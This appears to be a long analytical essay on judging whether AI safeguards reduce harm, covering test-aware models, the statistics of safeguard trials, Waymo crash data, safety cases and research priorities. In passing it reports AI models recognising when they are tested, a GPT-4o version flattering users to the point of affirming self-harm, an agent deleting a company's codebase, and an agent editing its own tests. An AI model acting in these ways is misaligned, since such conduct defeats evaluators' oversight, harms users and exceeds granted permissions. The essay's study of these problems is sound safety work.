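Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every input the model could meet in use at least some small probability. Developers could then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour across the whole distribution, including inputs they never sampled. But if realistic inputs make up one part in a trillion of the distribution, the method must detect probabilities below one in a trillion. The smallest probabilities in their experiments were about one in a billion.

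An assessor can include her suspicion in the calculation, but more testing won't remove it. Suppose she gives a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the model is dangerous and always recognises tests. If that hypothesis is true, every test will come back clean, so no number of clean results can lower its probability or bring her to 95% confidence that the model is safe. She needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest harm probabilities after release, when the requests are real, though by then users are exposed to whatever the tests missed.

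## How can one tell whether a safeguard reduces harm?

A clean result limits how much harm a system is likely to do with its safeguards switched on. It doesn't show whether the safeguards deserve any credit, because the system might have done just as little harm without them. A safeguard's effect is the difference between two amounts of harm in real use:

$$\text{effect} = \text{harm with the safeguard} - \text{harm without it}.$$

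A safeguard reduces harm if there is less harm with it than without it, including any harm it moves elsewhere. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a safeguard, so every method needs a substitute for the missing half of the comparison, such as similar patients, the same hospital last year, or a simulation.

### A filter that catches 90% of dangerous answers

Suppose a health chatbot answers 10,000 questions, and 100 of the answers would each lead to an injury. Its developers add a filter that blocks 90 of those answers, along with 400 harmless ones. These are invented figures for what might happen next:

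| Cause of injury | Without the filter | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dangerous answer reaches the user | 100 | 10 |
| A refused user finds the same bad advice elsewhere | 0 | 30 |
| A refused user misses advice that would have helped | 0 | 20 |
| A user trusts the filtered chatbot and stops checking | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The filter catches 90% of the dangerous answers but prevents only 25% of the injuries. If 60 refused users found the bad advice elsewhere instead of 30, there would be 105 injuries in total, more than without the filter. For a filter that sent cases to a person instead of blocking them, the table would need another row for the mistakes of overloaded reviewers.

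Tests of detection usually cover only the first row. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to choose instructions for a language model that screens requests. The method lets through as many harmless requests as it can, with a statistical guarantee that the rate of missed attacks stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee applies to missed attacks in data like the calibration data, so it can't show how many injuries the screening prevents.

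*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests different guardrails in the same agent, so that any difference in results comes from the guardrail. Besides missed attacks, it measures drawbacks that a detection score leaves out: false alarms, delays, and failures to complete ordinary tasks. However, the testers still choose the attacks.

A safeguard can also damage the output it is supposed to repair. *RAIL Guard* (2026), which evaluates and corrects the output of language model agents, reports that its intervention made quality worse in 12.4% of the cases where a repair failed. Models made these judgements, and the paper calls for a study of whether human experts agree.

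Better calibration doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose a hospital sends a case to a doctor whenever a model's confidence is below 80%. If developers correct an overconfident model so that its 99% predictions become 90% predictions, those cases still don't go to a doctor. The new figures are more accurate, but they prevent harm only if they change what someone does.

### How many cases a comparison needs

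Suppose developers randomly divide cases into two equal groups and use the safeguard in only one. Let $p_0$ be the rate of harm without the safeguard and $p_1$ the rate with it. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

$$n = (1.645+0.842)^2\;\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.645 is for a one-sided 5% test, under which a useless safeguard has a 5% chance of appearing to help. The 0.842 is for 80% power, meaning that the test has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of the stated size. The formula gives these numbers of cases per group:

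| Harm prevented by the safeguard | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 830 | 8,400 |
| 50% | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| 10% | 116,000 | 1.17 million |

For rare harms, detecting that a safeguard halves the rate of harm takes about $37/p_0$ cases per group, where $p_0$ is the rate without the safeguard. That is enough to expect about 37 harms in the group without the safeguard. If the harm occurs once in a million cases without the safeguard, each group needs about 37 million cases.

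Developers who mistook the chatbot filter's 90% detection rate for its effect would plan for 830 questions per group. Detecting its actual effect, a fall from 1% to 0.75%, would require about 17,000 per group. With only 830, they would probably find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the filter didn't work.

A one-sided test can only show whether a safeguard reduces harm. Developers who also want to know whether it increases harm should use a two-sided test, which needs about 27% more cases.

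A trial needs even more patients when developers assign whole hospitals to the two groups, because patients at one hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the trial needs 5.95 times as many patients, a ratio called the design effect. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% then requires about 22,000 patients, or 220 hospitals, in each group.

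Counting near misses instead of injuries would reduce these numbers, since near misses are more common. But the developers would then have to assume that a safeguard that prevents near misses also prevents injuries, which might not be true for a car that brakes at shadows.

### What each design can reveal about the unforeseen

| Design | Comparison | Harms nobody foresaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing one safeguard at a time | The same tests with and without it | Only those that the tests trigger and the scorer recognises |
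| Planted faults | Known faults caught and missed | None directly |
| Withheld hazards | Hazards handled and mishandled | Only surprises to the designers |
| Randomised or staggered release | Similar users or sites with and without it | Those common enough to change a broad outcome, such as injuries |
| Before-and-after records | The same system earlier and later | New kinds of incident, but not their cause |

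Removing safeguards one at a time can make each look almost useless. Suppose two filters each catch 80 of 100 attacks, and 75 of those are the same attacks. Together they catch 85. Removing either one lets through only five more attacks, but removing both lets through 85 more. Developers therefore need to test removing safeguards in combination as well, usually in a simulation, since switching off protection could harm real users.

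Testers can plant a known number of faults and use the share that reviewers catch to estimate how many real faults remain. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults and also find 20 real ones, they might estimate that there are $20/0.8 = 25$ real faults, five of them undiscovered. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for the faults that worry people most. Planting faults is more useful for checking equipment. For example, a deliberate leak in a supposedly isolated test environment would show whether the monitors detect it.

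To test a safeguard on withheld hazards, an outside group chooses the hazards and keeps them secret until the designers have finalized the safeguard and its settings. If the safeguard handles 14 of 20 kinds of hazard, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such hazards runs from 46% to 88%. Running each hazard 1,000 times would not narrow the interval much, because the uncertainty comes from having only 20 kinds.

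Even that interval applies only to the kinds of hazards this outside group would think of. Incidents that occurred after the designers had finished would be closer to real surprises. For example, evaluators could test a safeguard built from records up to 2024 on reconstructions of every serious incident from 2025. The results would predict future performance only if those incidents resemble future ones, and each set can be used only once, since the designers will study whatever their safeguard failed on.

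Randomised release lets investigators count harms without knowing how they come about. An unforeseen side effect will increase the total in the group with the safeguard, provided that investigators record all injuries and not only the harms on the safeguard's list.

However, the two groups must not affect each other. Suppose 100 attackers try to misuse a model in each group, and all would succeed without the safeguard. The safeguard stops 50 attackers in the protected group, who then open new accounts in the unprotected group and succeed there. The investigators will count 50 successful attacks in the protected group and 150 in the unprotected one. The safeguard will seem to cut successful attacks by two-thirds, although the total is still 200.

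Staggered release gives every site the safeguard eventually, but in random order. If a hospital group adds it to ten hospitals a month, the hospitals still waiting show what would have happened without it. Withholding the safeguard for a while is easier to justify because every hospital will get it. The comparison ends when the last hospital joins, so it can miss harms that take years to develop.

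Comparing records from before and after a safeguard is introduced is easy and can cover every user, but other things change over the same period. Suppose a company averages 10 incidents a month and introduces a safeguard after a month with 18 incidents. The following month will probably have fewer incidents even if the safeguard has no effect.

### Trials that measured what people did

A randomised trial from 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help people without laboratory experience do biology. It gave 153 novices either access to the models or only the internet, and measured their performance in a real laboratory. In the group with the models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, but the difference was not significant.

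The trial did not test a safeguard, and the models are now more than a year old. But it is a good example of measuring an outcome, because a model that answers biology questions well might still not help a beginner with lab work. The groups were small, and by the formula above, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 20%, so it could easily miss a doubling. Investigators could test a safeguard in the same way by giving both groups the models and switching the safeguard off for one group.

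*First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomised study in which 101 doctors gave 606 responses to medical cases and experts rated the responses for harm. AI assistance reduced the harm in generalists' responses. The rating scale covers harm from omitting an appropriate action as well as from taking a wrong one, so it could also measure harm from a refusal. However, the study relied on experts' judgements of the responses, and it tested AI assistance rather than a safeguard on an AI system.

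*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared ways for a language model to respond when a guardrail applies, and found that users' perceptions depended more on how the model responded than on why they made the request. How people feel about a refusal may affect what they do next, but judging the filter in the example requires knowing how many refused users then get bad advice elsewhere.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for trials of how AI systems affect human performance. Many of these standards could also apply to trials of safeguards, since a safeguard's effect also depends on how people respond to it.

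### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis make it possible to count actual injuries on a large scale. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These are the crashes per million miles:

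| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The comparison counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. It raises the human injury crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

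These are a company's figures about its own product, although peer-reviewed journals have published the method and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, provides an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, which include very minor contacts. They kept only the crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 crashes.

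Sixty-four of the remaining crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. The overall rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective, and they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

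Two methods with different weaknesses agree on injuries, which is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in these places. Critics mostly object to what people conclude from this. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the benefits of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The insurance figures don't separate out sober, attentive drivers, who would be a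 harder standard to meet.

Another complication is that many driverless cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on having a passenger, fell by about as much as injuries.

Robotaxis could also add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that this could reduce or even reverse the population benefit. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. But the break-even point depends on what the taxi trips replace. A robotaxi with 18% of the human injury rate could drive about 5.6 miles for every mile of human driving it replaced before injuries rose. If its passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, every mile adds some risk. In the extreme case where Waymo's trips replaced no driving,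 its cars would have added up to about 180 injury crashes instead of preventing 841.

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths. Its mileage is close to the 275 million that the rule of three requires to show a death rate no higher than the national one, but that figure assumes no fatal crashes. The Arizona newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another vehicle. With exactly one fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

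According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. For unforeseen harm, this is the most important objection. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. The federal data showed no crash of this kind in Phoenix, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so its favourable averages could not have revealed the hazard.

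Comparing types of crashes helps a little. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers. This doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs, but it can't show who crashes more. Rear-end crashes make up about 48% of injury crashes in Waymo's data, compared with about 17% for human drivers, but they are 48% less frequent per mile for Waymo. Their share is high because other types, such as crashes at intersections, fell even more.

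The Waymo record measures the effect of replacing a human driver with a whole system, and it combines data from many versions of the software. It can't show how much of the benefit comes from any one safeguard, such as the remote staff who advise a car when its software is uncertain. To find that out, Waymo would have to vary the safeguard while keeping the rest of the system the same.

### Safety cases and their doubts

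Developers usually have to decide whether to release a system before anyone has measured its effect. In aviation and nuclear power, they use a safety case to argue for release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Waymo prepares one before each release and later uses its crash record to check the process.

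AI systems make such arguments harder. Developers find out much of what a large model can do only after training it, whereas engineers design an aircraft part to a specification. Developers often have no correct answers to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than whatever people used before. Lee and colleagues also point out that a company may build its product on someone else's model, which can change without notice. After such a change, the company's evidence describes a system that no longer exists.

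One way to handle doubt is to write a separate argument about how far to trust the safety argument. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a scheme by Hawkins and colleagues that looks for gaps, called assurance deficits, in three places. Applied to a claim that the chatbot's filter halves injuries, it would raise these doubts:

- **Context:** the test questions may not resemble the questions people ask.
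- **Evidence:** the scorer may have mislabelled some dangerous answers as safe.
- **Inference:** blocking a dangerous answer may not prevent the injury.

In the filter example, the first two could be flawless and the claim that the filter reduces harm could still be false, if refused users were hurt in other ways. Adding test questions wouldn't reveal those injuries, so a trial would have to count them.

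Some methods assign a probability to each step and combine the probabilities. Multiplying them gives the right total only if the steps are independent. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* notes that the individual probabilities are uncertain and subjective, so a precise total can seem more rigorous than it is. It recommends combining numerical evidence with qualitative argument and continuing to revise both after release.

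An assessor can reasonably estimate the chance that a scorer mislabels an answer, because she can check a sample. She has no comparable sample of hazards that nobody has listed, so a numerical estimate seems less justified. A written list of the argument's assumptions is more useful for these hazards, since it gives an outsider specific claims to challenge.

### What companies promise about their safeguards

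Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frameworks describing how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

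No framework offered proof that its safeguards against misuse met the company's own standards, and no company scored above 25% on that criterion. None set a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to verify that the safeguards were sufficient, and both left it to their own discretion.

Companies scored even lower on unforeseen hazards. All twelve scored 10% or less on committing to look for previously unidentified kinds of risk. Nine scored 10% or less on having a structured process for spotting new kinds of risk after release, although Meta and Cohere scored 50%.

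A low score doesn't show that a safeguard fails, because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies commit to in the documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria come from a framework that members of the same organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop. Some of the missing items may be hard for any company to supply. For example, a company can't prove that a safeguard keeps the risk of a rare catastrophe below some limit if the comparison would take tens of millions of trials.

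All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference or suppression, even though such a promise requires no new science. Without it, the public may never learn about tests in which a safeguard failed.

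## Which research should come first?

Companies could already promise not to suppress outside evaluators' findings, but most other measures discussed so far need more research, and nobody can fund it all at once. Several groups have published research agendas for machine learning safety. Few of these agendas rank their items, and those that do use different criteria.

### Ten research gaps for physical systems

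Early agendas listed problems without ranking them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named five: harmful side effects, reward hacking, oversight that is impractical to provide often, unsafe exploration, and distribution shift. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) grouped anomaly detection, calibration and the search for hidden behaviour under monitoring. Both papers treated the model's uncertainty as one problem among several.

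The 2025 report by the National Academies covers machine learning in physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid. It identifies ten research gaps:

1. Tools for specifying and collecting training data
2. Benchmark datasets for safety-critical tasks
3. Learning algorithms for tasks divided into scenarios
4. Ways to prevent or detect the learning of non-causal patterns
5. Explanations of predictions that take less labour
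6. A general way to represent uncertainty about complex predictions
7. A general way to calibrate those representations
8. Verification that works for larger networks
9. Evaluation of whole systems throughout their lives
10. Metrics and guardrails for particular tasks and conditions

The gaps are numbered in the order of the chapter, so the numbers aren't a ranking. Gaps 6 and 7 concern the model's uncertainty. A self-driving car has to predict the paths of all the road users around it, and a common shortcut is to describe the uncertainty with a bell curve in many dimensions. If a van at a T-junction is equally likely to turn left or right, the bell curve peaks straight ahead, where the van will almost certainly not go.

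The committee addresses the developers' uncertainty mostly through open questions, such as whether an analysis of the task could bound how far conditions will shift, and whether anyone could estimate how many kinds of object are missing from the training data. It also distinguishes robustness (coping with slight departures from expected conditions) from resilience (coping with conditions nobody predicted), and finds that machine learning researchers have mostly not studied resilience.

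### The Singapore Consensus on general-purpose models

Agendas for chatbots and agents have different priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined proposals from earlier agendas with feedback from more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries. It sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues updated it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), adding a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, because a year of growing incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

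The update lists three priorities as critical. One is misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. Another is the safety of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The last is developing tests and controls that still work when a model can detect it is being tested.

The update discusses developers' uncertainty throughout, though it has no section on estimating a model's uncertainty. Casper and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed how readily a version of GPT-4o flattered its users, to the point of affirming self-harm. The update therefore recommends fast, broad searches for unknown risks before release. It reports that contributors largely agree on priorities, but not all agree on how to rank them.

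### What 53 experts preferred

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did ask for ratings. They invited 515 researchers to assess 105 technical research areas, and 53 took part, each rating only areas they knew. The experts said how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about an area. The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area's score:

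| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
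| Testing for cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Detecting unmeasured or hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |

Most of the areas in the table would reduce developers' uncertainty by showing what a model can do or will soon be able to do. None of the top 15 areas is about estimating a model's uncertainty.

The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, it would have come sixth. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas because too few people had rated them, and they advise reading the results as directional. The scale is also crude, since someone who thinks research in an area would cut severe harm by 20% and someone who thinks it would cut it by 90% might both strongly agree that the reduction is significant.

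### Criteria for a ranking

In a follow-up to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author rated research areas by importance, neglect and tractability, with one to three points for each. Neglect matters because the first few researchers in an area usually find easier and more valuable problems than the hundredth does. These are some of the ratings:

| Research area | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
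| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The post rates anomaly detection above interpretable uncertainty on both importance and neglect. Anomaly detection is meant to catch many kinds of hazard, including ones nobody has thought of, while calibrated confidence mainly helps the people who operate a system. The post compares confidence estimates to the dials in a chemical plant, which operators learn to ignore if the readings are unreliable. These ratings are the authors' judgements and are several years old, and neglect in particular can change quickly once an area becomes fashionable.

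Another criterion is testability, or whether anyone could tell that the research had succeeded. In the expert survey, the five areas with the most agreement all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection, which tend to have concrete goals. But favoring testable research puts work on unforeseen hazards at a disadvantage, because nobody can measure how many hazards a search missed without a complete list of them. One survey respondent similarly said that finding capabilities researchers already suspect may be feasible, but finding unexpected ones could be much harder.

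### Will better models solve the problem anyway?

Research adds less if ordinary progress in AI would have solved the problem without it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on standard capability tests into a single score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score across many models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

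Whether calibration tracked capability depended on the measure. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, correlated closely with capability, but a direct measure of calibration error did not. Hendrycks had earlier advised safety researchers against using the Brier score as their main measure of calibration for this reason.

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while a stronger model is always 99% confident and is right 95% of the time. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the weaker model has a Brier score of 0.24 and the stronger one has 0.05, where lower is better. Yet the weaker model is perfectly calibrated, while the stronger one makes five times as many errors as its confidence implies.

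Ren and colleagues' finding that calibration doesn't follow capability supports work on calibration, since more capable models won't automatically be better calibrated. It doesn't show that such work prevents much harm, because a measure of something irrelevant to harm would also fail to follow capability. It is also little evidence about epistemic uncertainty, since a model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing a fair coin from a trick one.

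Later evidence, including the Gemini 3.1 Pro and AbstentionBench results described earlier, also suggests that more capable models aren't automatically better calibrated or more likely to abstain. But Casper and colleagues report that frontier models hallucinate less than they used to, so progress solves some of the problem.

Progress in AI has made other problems worse. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. It concluded that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, waiting for them will make developers more uncertain about alignment. This is a good reason to fund work on testing early.

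### The case for better uncertainty estimates

Manchingal and Cuzzolin argue that machine learning puts too much weight on fitting data, and that models should also learn to represent their epistemic uncertainty. On this view, researchers need different mathematics, such as the random sets described earlier, because better ensembles and calibration are not enough.

The National Academies report puts the best image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet at 97%, while safety-critical systems are commonly required to have an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times too high, and the committee doesn't expect existing machine learning methods to close the gap alone. But if a component could reliably identify the cases where its predictions are uncertain, engineers could accept only the confident predictions and use a radar, a second sensor or a person for the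 rest. The report lists the ability to quantify uncertainty first among four qualities that such components need.

Showing that the estimates are good enough is difficult. By the rule of three, demonstrating an error rate below one in a billion would take about three billion accepted predictions without an error. Current estimates also miss errors that all of a model's versions share. Supporters can reply that an estimate doesn't need to meet this standard by itself. If it sends half of the dangerous errors to a working backup, it halves the harm from them, and other safeguards can deal with the rest.

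### Bounds that don't rely on the model's confidence

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does. The safety argument doesn't rely on the system's own confidence, so errors in that confidence can't undermine it.

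This approach would deal with the agent that edits its tests while completely certain of what it is doing. The approach's weak point is its world model. As with the unsinkable ship, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the analysis omits something important, which the proof doesn't cover.

Bengio, Russell and Tegmark co-wrote the proposal and sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, but the Consensus says such methods can't yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Its more modest goal of proving properties of the software around a model, such as containment measures, seems a better first target. A program that blocks network connections is far simpler than a world model of medicine or finance, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed what can happen when supposed isolation fails. General progress in AI may also help, because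 systems that write better proofs would make verification easier.

### Removing hazards by design

A developer who removes a capability doesn't need to know how often the model would have misused it. One way to remove a capability is to filter the training data, as Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did with text about biological hazards. According to Casper and colleagues, this made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as post-training methods did. The best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only a few hundred steps of deliberate retraining.

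Filtering works only for hazards that somebody has listed. Limiting what a system can do depends less on such a list. According to the Consensus, risk generally rises with autonomy, breadth and competence, and systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is highly competent but narrow and doesn't act on its own, while a robotic lawn mower acts on its own but can do very little. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. It could not have done this without permission to delete files, whatever its reason.

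Restricting an agent makes it less useful. Customers buy agents for their ability to act without supervision, and a company that restricts its agent may lose business to one that doesn't. Some of this loss of usefulness may be avoidable, since many everyday requests don't need the most capable model or broad permissions. But some users will need both, and this approach offers them little.

### Better tests and reports first

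In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research has to provide evidence that dangerous behaviour is absent, which takes stricter standards than showing that a capability is present. Navaie proposes eight principles for how researchers should support their claims, including publishing failures along with successes, commissioning at least one independent team to try to refute any major safety claim, and keeping a register of known uncertainties.

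In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met the standard for transparency, and only one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim (95% confidence interval 0% to 27.8%).

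Navaie takes this as evidence that independent verification is rare. It probably is, but this way of counting would miss much of the verification that does happen, because other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, too late for the original paper to cite them. Searching later papers for replications would be a fairer test. Navaie also coded the ten papers alone, though a larger study with a second coder is under way.

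In a separate audit of eight papers, the scoring system gave fairly consistent results. This suggests that people can apply the standards, but not that papers with high scores make more reliable claims or that stricter reporting prevents harm. The case for stricter reporting rests on comparisons with medicine and aviation, where similar rules seem to have helped.

Still, independent testing is the only approach that would make spending on the others more effective. Developers of new uncertainty measures and safeguards have often run the only tests of them, so funders can't tell which ones work. Tests prevent no harm on their own, though, and a funder who paid only for tests would have no measures or safeguards to release.

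### A worked ranking

Suppose a developer can afford one of two methods. Method A halves foreseen harm, which is currently 10 units a year, so it prevents 5. Method B reduces unforeseen harm, $U$, by a tenth. It prevents more than method A only if

$$0.1\,U > 5, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad U > 50.$$

Nobody knows $U$. Say the developer gives an 80% probability to its being 20 and a 20% probability to its being 200. The table shows how much harm each choice would prevent, including the choice to run a study that reveals $U$ before picking a method:

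| | $U = 20$ | $U = 200$ | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Method B | 2 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Study first, then the better method | 5 | 20 | 8 |

The study raises the average from 5.6 to 8, so it is worth up to 2.4 units. For a single choice between two methods that do no harm, a study can't be worth more than either method, because it only improves the choice. But several developers can use the same result. If three developers of similar systems face this choice, the study is worth up to 7.2 units in total, which is more than the 5 or 5.6 that one developer could expect from either method.

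Method B's effect is also a guess. If B reduces unforeseen harm by only 2%, $U$ has to exceed 250 before B is the better choice, but if the reduction is 20%, $U$ only has to exceed 25. A trial of method B could therefore be as useful as an estimate of $U$.

Researchers could estimate $U$ by collecting the hazard lists developers wrote before releasing earlier systems and checking which of the harms that followed were listed. If unlisted harms were three times as large as listed ones, a similar system with 10 units of foreseen harm would have a $U$ of about 30, and method A would be better. The study would miss harms nobody reported and catastrophes that haven't happened yet, so it would probably be more reliable for moderate harms than for the worst ones.

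Some evidence suggests that foreseen harm is still large. Casper and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. They also cite a way to notice unforeseen harm early with few resources. Dai and colleagues (2026) analyzed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found sharp increases in discussion of emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it.

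### Which disagreements are real?

The groups disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. The National Academies committee did not focus on chatbots, while the Singapore Consensus excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Engineers can keep checking a car's uncertainty estimates against what other road users do. An agent that deliberately breaks a rule may have no relevant uncertainty to estimate. So it is reasonable to give uncertainty estimates a high priority for cars and a lower one for agents.

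Different time horizons explain some of the disagreement over which research should come first. O'Brien and colleagues asked what $10 million could achieve in two years. On that basis, controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces received 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Guaranteed safe AI would probably also do badly by that standard, but its supporters could accept this and still want to fund it over ten years. The Singapore Consensus says that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. For agents already in use, it would be hard to justify waiting for proofs when developers can restrict permissions and commission independent tests now.

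Other disagreements are factual. People who want better uncertainty estimates expect them to remain useful under unplanned shifts, and people who prefer external bounds doubt it. Tests on hazards that an outside group has kept secret could provide evidence either way. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI believe that someone can write an accurate enough world model for an open environment. For now, the best evidence for that would be a working example in a limited setting, such as a warehouse, followed by a count of the accidents the model left out.

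The case for removing hazards by design depends on how much usefulness people will give up and whether competitors accept the same limits. The case for better reporting depends on whether developers act on what they learn. Casper and colleagues say that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent the incidents that researchers had predicted. If that is typical, better evidence will prevent much less harm unless customers, insurers or regulators respond to it.
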